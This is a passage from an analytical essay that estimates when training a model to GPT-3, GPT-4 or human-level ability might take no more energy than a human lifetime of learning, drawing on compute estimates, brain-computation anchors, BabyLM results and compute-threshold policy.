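- Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, calculated 27.4 GWh for the servers and 5.4 for the building, or 32.8 in total.
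- *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach* (2023) gives a range of 52 to 62 GWh.

These estimates aren't independent, because they rely on the same reported cluster. They differ mainly in the power they assign to each chip. Morand and colleagues assume 57 million chip-hours at about 575 watts per chip with everything included, while Minde assumes 60 million chip-hours at 813 watts before cooling. EPRI's 22 megawatts is peak power, and EPRI notes that a data centre is unlikely to draw that much around the clock. The true figure could well be nearer 40 GWh than 50. At the slow rate, the crossing date varies by only five months across the range from 33 to 62 GWh, so 50 GWh is accurate enough for this purpose.

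Minde estimates GPT-4's training compute at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by multiplying a reported 1.7 trillion parameters by 13 trillion tokens and by six FLOP per parameter per token. But 25,000 A100s running at peak speed for 100 days could perform only about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Minde's method counts every parameter for every token, which overstates the compute if GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, as is widely reported. EPRI's report puts Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 20 times GPT-4's compute. That implies GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 30% of the A100s' peak capacity, which is normal for a large run.

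The same error affects Minde's estimate that GPT-3 would have taken 114 MWh on GPT-4's cluster. With 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, the ratio of GPT-3's compute to GPT-4's is seven times larger, and GPT-3's run would have taken nearly 800 MWh.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 GWh to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. It multiplied 246 million H100-hours by 700 watts, then by 2.03 for the rest of the computing hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by three-quarters because chips draw less than their peak power during training. The chip-hours are the least certain input, because Epoch AI extrapolated them from xAI's often vague public statements about Grok 3 and about how much larger the new run was. The total is at least physically plausible. According to EPRI, the xAI data centre had a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts when it trained Grok 3, and at three-quarters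 of that it would use 310 GWh in about 115 days.

GPT-4's training run used about as much energy as 2,900 people get from food over 20 years, and Grok 4's used about as much as 17,700 people do.

### The crossing dates

The table gives the formula's date for each level, with chips improving 40% a year throughout.

| Level and original energy | Human budget | Methods 3-fold a year | Methods 6-fold | Methods 16-fold |
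|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019, 4 to 7 MWh | Whole body | at release | at release | at release |
| | Brain only | 2019 | 2019 | 2019 |
| GPT-3, May 2020, 1,287 MWh | Whole body | mid-2023 | mid-2022 | late 2021 |
| | Brain only | mid-2024 | early 2023 | early 2022 |
| GPT-4, March 2023, 50 GWh | Whole body | late 2028 | late 2026 | late 2025 |
| | Brain only | late 2029 | late 2027 | early 2026 |
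| Grok 4, July 2025, 310 GWh | Whole body | mid-2032 | early 2030 | mid-2028 |
| | Brain only | mid-2033 | late 2030 | early 2029 |

At the fast rate, the energy needed to train a model to GPT-4's level would already have fallen below both budgets, but no published run comes close to reaching that level with so little energy. Ai2's Olmo 3 7B, released in late 2025, may not match GPT-4, yet pre-training it took 315 MWh, 18 times the whole-body budget.

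Test scores give a more favourable estimate. In MIRI's data, a model first scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The compute needed for that score then fell about 9-fold a year until July 2025, or roughly 170-fold in total. That would shrink a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²³, which takes about 120 MWh on H100s, seven times the whole-body budget. For July 2025, the formula gives about 340 MWh at the middle rate and 35 MWh at the fast one, so progress on this index was between the two. But the index favours newer models, so the 9-fold rate probably overstates the fall at GPT-4's level.

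We can also judge the dates by the compute they require. At the slow rate, GPT-4's brain-only crossing comes in late 2029 and requires training a model to GPT-4's level with about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a little over half of what Phi-2 used to beat GPT-3's score. That is a demanding target for the next three years. At the fast rate, the crossing requires 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixth of Phi-2's compute. It would need to have happened already, and nothing in the published record suggests that it has.

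### What moves the dates

The starting energy of a run has little effect on the crossing date. With *Carbontracker*'s much lower figure for GPT-3, 189 MWh, the crossing would come only 16 months earlier at the slow rate. The next table gives the crossing dates for the brain-only budget, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | GPT-3's level | GPT-4's level |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: methods 3-fold, chips 40% a year | mid-2024 | late 2029 |
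| Half the starting energy | early 2024 | mid-2029 |
| Chips improve 25% a year | late 2024 | mid-2030 |
| Whole-body budget instead | mid-2023 | late 2028 |
| Ten times the energy, to cover experiments | early 2026 | mid-2031 |
| Methods 6-fold a year | early 2023 | late 2027 |
| Methods 1.57-fold a year | late 2027 | mid-2035 |
| Methods 3-fold, shrinking with run size | late 2026 | mid-2038 |
| No gain from methods | late 2037 | mid-2051 |

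**Chips alone.** If methods stopped improving and chips became 40% more efficient each year, GPT-3's run would fit the brain-only budget in about 17.5 years. GPT-4's original run would take 28 years at that rate, but it will probably never fit a human budget on conventional chips. It needs a 14,300-fold gain over the A100 to fit the brain-only budget and a 2,860-fold gain to fit the whole-body budget. The central estimate for the limit of present chip technology is about 370 times the A100's peak efficiency, and the optimistic end is about 1,800 times.

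This case has some empirical support. According to Zhang and colleagues, the compute that open models need for knowledge-heavy tests has barely fallen. If the same is true of the knowledge-heavy part of GPT-4's ability, its crossing could be closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

The row with methods improving 1.57-fold a year covers the case where gains shrink with run size. It uses the rate Patel and Han measured in very small runs. At that rate, the date when training to GPT-4's level would take a human lifetime's energy is delayed by five and a half years.

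The row below it is a harsher test. Suppose that each year brings a method that cuts compute 3-fold at the model's original size, and that its saving shrinks in smaller runs as the transformer's does:

saving = 3 × (C ÷ C₀)^0.247

C₀ is the original run's compute, and C is the compute the task needs before the new method arrives. For GPT-3, the first method saves 3-fold, the second 2.3-fold and the third 1.9-fold. After four years, the total saving is 20-fold, instead of the 81-fold it would be if every method saved 3-fold. The total can never exceed about 85-fold, because at that point a new method would save nothing, and any further drop in energy has to come from more efficient chips. At GPT-4's level, these shrinking savings add nearly nine years to the time needed to reach a human lifetime's energy.

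Not every method behaves this way. According to Epoch AI, the transformer makes training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale, while multi-query attention saves nothing in training and mainly makes finished models more efficient to run.

Counting experiments and failed runs multiplies the total energy by 1.5 to 10 in the cases with published figures. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model from Switzerland, provides another case. Its logged production runs took about 2 million of the project's 9 million chip-hours, or 1.1 GWh, which gives a multiple of 4.5. This is slightly too high because the log is missing some stages of the final training, but it is close to Ai2's 5.3 for Olmo 3.

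Counting ten times as much energy delays the crossing by 19 months at the slow rate. In the earlier example of a student model, including the electricity used to generate its training text raised the total from 12 to 26 MWh, which adds six months. Including all the energy used to train its teacher, a 44-fold increase, would add more than two and a half years. These delays don't apply to a developer who reruns a published recipe on published text.

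The date depends most on the yearly gain from methods, and the main doubt is whether that gain holds in small training runs. Counting only the brain's energy, training a model to GPT-4's level would match a human lifetime in early 2026 at the fast rate of gain and in 2038 at the shrinking rate. Changing any one of the chip trend, the starting energy, the human budget or the treatment of experiments moves the date by at most two years. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of the yearly gain by close to a factor of ten.

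The assumed rate also matters more for newer models, because their training energy has further to fall. Raising it from 3-fold to 6-fold brings the brain-only crossing forward by 16 months for GPT-3, 26 months for GPT-4 and 31 months for Grok 4. For GPT-4's level, around 2030 is a reasonable central guess, and the mid-2030s are quite possible.

### Why the largest runs use more energy each year

The energy needed to reach an old capability level is falling, but the largest training runs are using more. Their energy use rose 240-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, in just over five years, or about 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and chips that improve 40% a year offset only a small part of this growth.

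The better-known trend is for power, which EPRI finds has grown 2.2-fold a year for frontier runs since 2018. Energy has grown faster because the runs also last longer. EPRI's simple model divides the growth in compute by the growth in duration and in chip efficiency:

4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 = 2.27

Spreading a run over more days reduces the power it needs but not the total energy it uses. Leaving out the duration term gives 4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.9, which matches the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

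More efficient training hasn't slowed this growth. EPRI notes that DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests with about a tenth of the compute, and that American cloud companies announced large increases in AI investment after DeepSeek's next model came out. Morand and colleagues found that the energy use of training runs rose exponentially over a decade despite better hardware and methods. They describe the pattern as consistent with a rebound effect, in which people respond to greater efficiency by building something bigger. The two trends occurred together in their data, but the data can't establish how large the runs would have been without the savings.

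The growth in training energy also lengthens the wait for each new model. At the slow rate, the brain-only crossing comes 4.1 years after release for GPT-3, 6.7 years for GPT-4 and 7.9 years for Grok 4. If training energy keeps growing 2.9-fold a year, the wait for new frontier models will lengthen by about nine months every year.

Epoch AI expects the largest single training runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A 100-day run at 4 gigawatts would use 9,600 GWh. The energy needed to train to the same level would then take about ten more years to fall to the brain-only budget at the slow rate, or seven at the middle one. EPRI doubts that such growth can last, since doubling every year means a thousandfold increase in a decade. It thinks compute growth of 4-fold a year will almost certainly slow by the 2030s.

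### What a 3.5 MWh training run looks like

An H100 chip, rated at 700 watts, uses 3.5 MWh in 5,000 hours, or about seven months, counting the chip alone. With the factors that Epoch AI used for Grok 4, each H100 accounts for about 1,280 watts and uses the same energy in 2,740 hours, or just under four months.

At the rental prices Epoch AI used for Grok 4, $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the run would cost between $5,200 and $6,000. The whole-body budget allows five times as many hours, which would cost about $26,000 to $30,000.

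The smaller run performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP at the efficiency assumed earlier, enough to train a model with a billion parameters on 580 billion tokens. GPT-3 has 175 times as many parameters but was trained on only a little over half as much text. The smaller run doesn't require a special building, a new power line or a large team. The main difficulties are knowing which training recipe to use and having the text.

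### Training-compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act treats a model as a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run on an H100 limited to the lifetime energy of a human brain would use nearly 3,000 times less compute than that, and one limited to the lifetime energy of the whole body would use more than 500 times less.

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, considers how better methods would affect a stricter regime, in which governments ban training above a compute threshold and move all large clusters into monitored data centres. Dangerous models may come to need less compute than the threshold, so governments would have to keep lowering it. They may also become trainable on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett writes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a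 catastrophically dangerous model. He considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a technique, and suggests that lasting restraint would also require limits on AI research.

A human-sized run would be very hard to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. This can work for a run that needs tens of millions of chip-hours. But a human-sized run needs only 2,740, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s uses in about a minute and a half, and no realistic audit could rule out a gap that small.

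The computation needed to match a model would fall below a legal threshold long before the energy needed fell to that of a human lifetime. Training Grok 3 took about 40 times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone could match it with less than 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2028 at the slow rate, by early 2027 at the middle rate, and by the middle of this year at the fast rate. Chip efficiency doesn't affect these dates, because the threshold is measured in operations, not electricity.

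A threshold still covers the first model to reach a new level of capability, as long as frontier training runs keep getting larger. With a human lifetime's energy, anyone could today train a model at about GPT-3's level, which few people would want to regulate. The concern is a level that proves dangerous when it first appears. For such a level, the formula roughly estimates how long a threshold can keep others from reaching it. If savings are smaller in small runs, that period is longer, possibly by many years.

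In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues that protections aimed at high-compute models leave serious gaps for small ones, but that simply tightening the limits would disrupt ordinary work. Puri calculates that common business and academic tasks, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer calls, need more compute than the fraud and disinformation campaigns simulated in the paper, though these calculations mostly concern running models rather than training them. A rule strict enough to catch a 3.5 MWh training run would similarly have to cover most university laboratories and many small companies.

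## How far is a system of human-level ability from learning on a human lifetime's energy?

No training run has yet clearly produced a system with the all-round ability of an educated adult, so there is no initial energy figure from which to measure a decline. The alternative is to start with humans, the only learners known to reach that level, and estimate how much computation a brain performs while a person grows up.

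### The computation in a lifetime of learning

Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do any task a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts. His main method models the brain's mechanisms, chiefly the signals that pass between its cells. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between cells, and each passes a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, or one to about 50 operations per signal.

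He gives less weight to a second method, which estimates the computation needed to match a part of the brain whose work AI can already approximate, such as the visual cortex, and scales that up to the whole brain. A third method uses the Landauer limit. At body temperature, a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so it can't be performing vastly more operations a second than that in any conventional sense. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

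These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum a computer needs may be lower. Carlsmith says that little, if any, of the evidence is conclusive, and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low figures.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned the speed into a total. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

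10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting 20 years of learning instead of 32 gives 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, so a lifetime of learning amounts to only two or three GPT-3 runs. GPT-4's training run was probably about 20 times larger than the 32-year total.

Multiplying a brain's speed by time gives an estimate of the computation it uses to learn, because a brain learns while it runs. Training an AI model and using it take separate amounts of computation. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train.

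### Why Cotra distrusted the figure

Cotra wanted to know how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with the methods of 2020. The lifetime total was one of several "anchors" she considered. Even on the assumption that it was the right one, she put the median requirement about 1,000 times higher, for four reasons:

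- Models already needed far more experience than a person gets. She counted GPT-3's training text as about 100 human lifetimes of reading and the experience of OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, as 200.
- A model that runs on more computation than a brain usually has more parameters and therefore needs more data, so the penalty for a larger model counts twice.
- A quick comparison of technology with nature suggested that manufactured things use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Training is more like making.
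- Babies may be born with a head start from evolution, such as a feel for faces, physical objects or the structure of language.

She then gave the whole hypothesis little weight, because if it were right, companies could have trained a transformative model in 2020 for between $30 million and $1 billion, and she thought one of them would have done it. In Epoch AI's summary of her report, the lifetime anchor has a weight of 5%, compared with a combined 65% for three hypotheses that extrapolate from the behaviour of neural networks and centre on 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP.

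Results since then give her doubts some support. By 2025 the largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, within a factor of two of 1,000 lifetimes, and much better methods than those of 2020. The resulting models are very capable but haven't yet changed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is modest evidence, because a median marks only an even chance.

### Two parts of the gap

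At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 20 watts, the brain's efficiency is:

10¹⁵ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule

An H100 performs about 2.8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule after allowing for utilisation and overhead. The energy gap between a large training run and a brain depends on the number of operations and the energy used per operation.

| | Large 2025 run | Brain, 32 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
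| FLOP per joule | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹³ | 180 |
| Energy | about 500 GWh | 5.6 MWh | 90,000 |

The brain-only budget covers 20 years rather than 32, and Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is 310 GWh rather than 500 GWh. Both are lower by a similar factor, so the ratio of 310 GWh to 3.5 MWh is also about 90,000.

Both ratios fit the pattern in Cotra's report, which compares machines with their counterparts in nature. AI uses 180 times as much energy per operation as the brain, within her range of 10 to 1,000 for running a machine. Training uses 90,000 times as much energy as a human lifetime of learning, near the top of her range for building a machine.

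The total doesn't depend on Carlsmith's estimate, because the power a brain uses is well measured. Only the split does:

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Excess operations in the 2025 run | Excess energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500-fold | 180-fold |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5-fold | 18,000-fold |

Whether closing the gap depends more on better learning methods or better chips turns on how much computation the brain does. If the low estimates are right, chips are already nearly as efficient as the brain, and almost all the wasted energy comes from how models learn. If the high estimates are right, models already learn with nearly as few operations as a person, and the waste comes from the chips. Silicon chips could not close the gap in that case, because they would reach their expected limits before improving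 18,000-fold.

With the middle estimate of the brain's computation, neither the brain's energy efficiency nor its learning efficiency would be enough alone. If chips reached the brain's energy efficiency, which is about where present technology would end up after losses, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still use 2,800 MWh. A learning method that matched the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP but ran on H100s would use about 990 MWh, which is less than GPT-3 used but 57 times the whole-body budget. To fit that budget on H100s, the method would have to use 1/57 of the brain's computation. With the low estimate of 10¹³ FLOP per second, a method that only matched the brain would use about 10 MWh on H100s, which is within the budget.

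### Is there room for software beyond the brain?

Forethought's March 2025 note on physical limits estimates how much learning methods could improve. It uses the same 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime and assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person.

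The note then adds four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain. People spend only a small part of their time in focused study, and their learning material could be much better. Evolution also built brains by blind search, under biological constraints. Differences between people suggest that the typical brain isn't close to the best possible design. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of about 12.

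AFP reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra, but there is no public figure for its training compute. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP looks impossible for that date, because on B200 chips it would use about 63,000 GWh, or 26 gigawatts for 100 days, and Epoch AI expects the largest runs to draw only 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. If frontier training compute kept growing 5-fold a year from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Astra could have used less than that, since GPT-5 took only about a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

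Using 3 × 10²⁷ instead of 10²⁹ reduces the shortfall against a human lifetime from five orders of magnitude to about 3.5, and Forethought's total range becomes 7.5 to 13.5 orders of magnitude. This smaller shortfall is meaningful only if the resulting model has human-level ability. Otherwise, the calculation doesn't show how much a human-level system would need.

Forethought's range of four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the brain rests on judgement, and no measured gain comes close to the top of it. Ho and colleagues found a 22,000-fold saving in language modelling over 11 years, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, and that includes the arrival of the transformer. Training on H100s within the whole-body energy budget would require matching the brain's learning efficiency and then improving on it 57-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, which is well below the bottom of Forethought's range.

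### Words heard and tokens read

Much of the excess computation comes from training on far more words than a person hears. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) gives the usual assumption that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, which comes to 40 to 140 million over 20 years. Meta trained its third generation of Llama models on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is 80,000 to 280,000 times as many. In a 2026 essay on whether data shortages could slow AI progress, Forethought estimates the gap for current models at 100,000 to 1 million times.

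Cotra put GPT-3's training data at 100 lifetimes by assuming that a person takes in text at reading speed for 32 years without a break. At the 2 to 7 million words a year that a person hears, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would be 1,000 to 3,500 lifetimes.

People also learn from far fewer words than models do, but appear to use more computation per word. If a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years and hears 64 to 224 million words in that time, it performs roughly 10¹⁶ operations per word. GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a reported 13 trillion tokens, performed about 1.5 × 10¹² per token, thousands of times fewer. This comparison overstates the difference, since a brain also spends its operations on seeing, moving and everything else it does while no one is talking.

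The main objection to counting words at all is that children also learn through senses other than hearing. A child sees the dog as well as hearing the word. Whether sight explains the gap is an open question, and *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, exists partly to study it.

### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, run every year since 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a human amount of language. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. A person might encounter about 100 million words in their first 13 years, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

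Training these models takes very little electricity. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reference model with about 120 million parameters that processed 1.6 billion tokens in ten passes through its training text. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that is 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the efficiency Ai2 achieved with a model of similar size, the run would use about 3 kilowatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses about 2,300 kilowatt-hours in 13 years. Energy therefore isn't the obstacle when the training data is human-sized, because a run could use 700 times as much energy on the same words and still match the child's brain.

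The obstacle is what the models learn. The standard grammar test uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, and counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct one. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) compared the best BabyLM entries with related models and found that they generally don't reach human level on such tests. Training on text that resembles what children hear had mixed effects. The winner of the 2024 round trained on a mixture with only about 10% child-directed speech, and the winner of the 2025 small track used none.

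Even this comparison favors the models in some ways. A child hears each sentence once, whereas most models in the survey went through their training text 3 to 10 times. People can also judge whether a single sentence is correct, which is harder than picking the correct sentence from a pair.

Training on so little text limits general ability more than grammar. The organisers of the 2025 round wanted to use worked examples in the prompt instead of some of the extra training their tests require, but found that the models couldn't reliably learn that way. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal circuits behind this skill formed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Learning a new task from a few examples was GPT-3's main advance, and children can do it after far less exposure to language.

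### Does more computation make up for less data?

If a person can learn from few words because the brain does a lot of computation on each one, then models trained on little text should improve with more compute. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between training FLOP and performance in such models. Models did better when they read the text more times, so for 2025 the organisers capped the total words read, counting repeats, at a billion for most tracks and 100 million for the smallest. They thought hundreds of repetitions implausible as a model of childhood, and they didn't want richer teams to win by using more computing power.

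The relation between FLOP and performance weakened under the data cap, and Charpentier and colleagues did not find a complete correlation in 2025. The most effective entries changed the network or the training objective, and the winners included a diffusion model (one that learns by repairing corrupted text) and a mixture-of-experts model. So there is room for better methods at a fixed amount of data. The most popular idea was to arrange text from simple to complex, roughly the order of a child's experience, but it hasn't consistently helped.

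Two attempts to make training more like childhood have also had disappointing results. In 2024, no entry trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline. In 2025, a new track let a larger model correct a smaller one, as a parent might correct a child. Some of the corrected models beat their baseline, but scores were generally higher on the ordinary 100-million-word track.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the contest's rules limit how much text a model sees but not how much computation it uses, which makes the contest a useful test of trading compute for data. No result so far shows a model closing the gap with people by using more compute. The fourth round, announced in February in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), keeps both text limits and adds Dutch and Chinese to English.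 A method that works in all three languages would be more convincing than one tuned to English grammar tests.

### Can a model and a person have the same capability?

Comparing GPT-3 with a later model on one test is reasonable because the two have similar strengths, but people and models have different strengths. A frontier model has read more law, medicine and chemistry than anyone could in a lifetime, yet it can still fail at things that people pick up in an afternoon. Forethought calls this profile "spiky" and expects it to last. Its essay predicts that when AI first matches human researchers, it will know far more, work far faster and run in far more copies, but will generalise worse and need much more data.

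The answer therefore depends on which part of human ability the comparison uses as its target. The easiest target to measure is a score, such as the average mark of qualified professionals on an exam. It is also the most favourable to models, since exams reward knowledge, which models have more of than people do. A stricter target is the work itself, such as a year of an accountant's output with a normal rate of errors. Nobody has published a training run known to meet that standard across a whole profession, so the starting energy for this target is unknown.

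The strictest version of the comparison requires a system to match a person's ability to learn. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from little new data, and that a large collection of slowly acquired skills doesn't qualify. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, less than 1/2,500 as much. The essay adds that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off, and players conjecture that this was because the few hundred people at its level met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it.

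The essay also claimed that no language model had produced a correct and new idea in any academic field, which no longer holds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists recent AI work that includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. Slow learning evidently doesn't prevent original work, at least in fields with plentiful text and checkable answers. But because of it, AI could reach human-level output and human-level learning many years apart.

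The comparison can also be biased against models. One trained model covers many professions, and a company can run thousands of copies without retraining, while each person has to learn from scratch. If training a model takes 90,000 times the energy a brain uses to learn, and its copies then do the work of 90,000 people, the training energy per worker is about the same as a person's. This doesn't change the crossing date, which concerns the energy of a single training run, but it explains why a company might see little reason to reduce that energy to the human level.

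### The case for a far cheaper way to learn

The brain shows that some physical process can reach human ability on 20 watts and about a hundred million words. The brain's way of learning also seems to be general. Forethought's essay notes that evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, but the same learning process also works for string theory.

One objection to comparing AI training with a human lifetime is that evolution did most of the human's training. Cotra estimated that all animal brains since the first neurons have performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more than one human lifetime of learning. If a model that starts from random weights has to repeat even a tiny part of evolution's search, a human lifetime is the wrong standard.

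The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, which limits how much evolution can have passed on. A brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so the genome can't specify them one by one the way a trained model's file specifies its parameters. A baby must inherit mostly a plan for a brain and a way of learning, with a modest amount of built-in knowledge. A plan of that size is small enough that researchers could, in principle, find it.

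Cotra wasn't convinced that researchers would find a compact plan soon. If one were easy to discover, she reasoned, someone should already have made a model that learns a new video game in minutes. She calculated that the search would have cost only about $2.25 million for a network about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain, and as of 2020 several attempts had failed. Her argument is weaker now that large models learn some tasks from a prompt, but they acquired that skill through enormous training runs, not a compact plan.

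A brain-like method might also be slow to train. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Steven Byrnes asks whether ten copies of a brain-like learner could have different experiences in parallel and then combine what they learned. If they couldn't, training would have to go through a lifetime in order, but it wouldn't use more energy. About 250 H100s could run the learner at 100 times human speed and finish 32 years of experience in under four months, using the same 990 MWh.

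### The case that scale is necessary

The historical evidence suggests that scale matters. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute accounts for most of the performance of the best models, and some of the most valuable methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs. More computation helped even in BabyLM's tiny runs. Genewein and colleagues expect the compute needed for a given level of capability to keep falling 3-fold to 6-fold a year, but they warn that more advanced AI might need much larger models, and that a large share of useful work might depend on them.

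On this view, small models can match old test scores by learning a narrow range of things well, but general ability needs a large network and a wide range of examples, and neither can be reduced much. The brain is consistent with this view, because by Cotra's figures it has between 570 and 5,700 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters.

The two cases make different predictions:

| | If a far cheaper method exists | If scale is necessary |
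|---|---|---|
| First human-level system | Could come from a run no larger than today's | Comes from a run well above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Energy at that level afterwards | Can drop suddenly, by a factor of hundreds | Falls steadily, then slows as runs shrink |
| Models trained on 100 million words | Keep improving towards people | Level off far below them |
| Small models that match old scores | Are also good at new tasks | Do badly on unfamiliar tasks |
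| Main source of later savings | A new way of learning | Better chips |

The third row is the easiest to check, but the evidence so far is inconclusive. BabyLM entries have improved from year to year but still score below people, and Forethought considers it unclear how much the data efficiency of language models has improved over time. A fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score doesn't show that data efficiency has improved, because a developer can save FLOP by choosing better text while still training on trillions of tokens.

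Both cases could be partly right. A large pre-training run may correspond to evolution, while what a finished model learns from documents and examples in its prompt may be closer to a person's education. Reading or writing a million tokens takes roughly a tenth of a kilowatt-hour to a few kilowatt-hours on the models Ai2 measured, so this second kind of learning already uses little energy. Forethought describes it as much more data-efficient than training from scratch, but less flexible than human learning and unable to continue over similarly long periods. If those limits were overcome, a model could learn a profession using less energy than a student does, although its initial training run would still use more energy than a human lifetime of learning.
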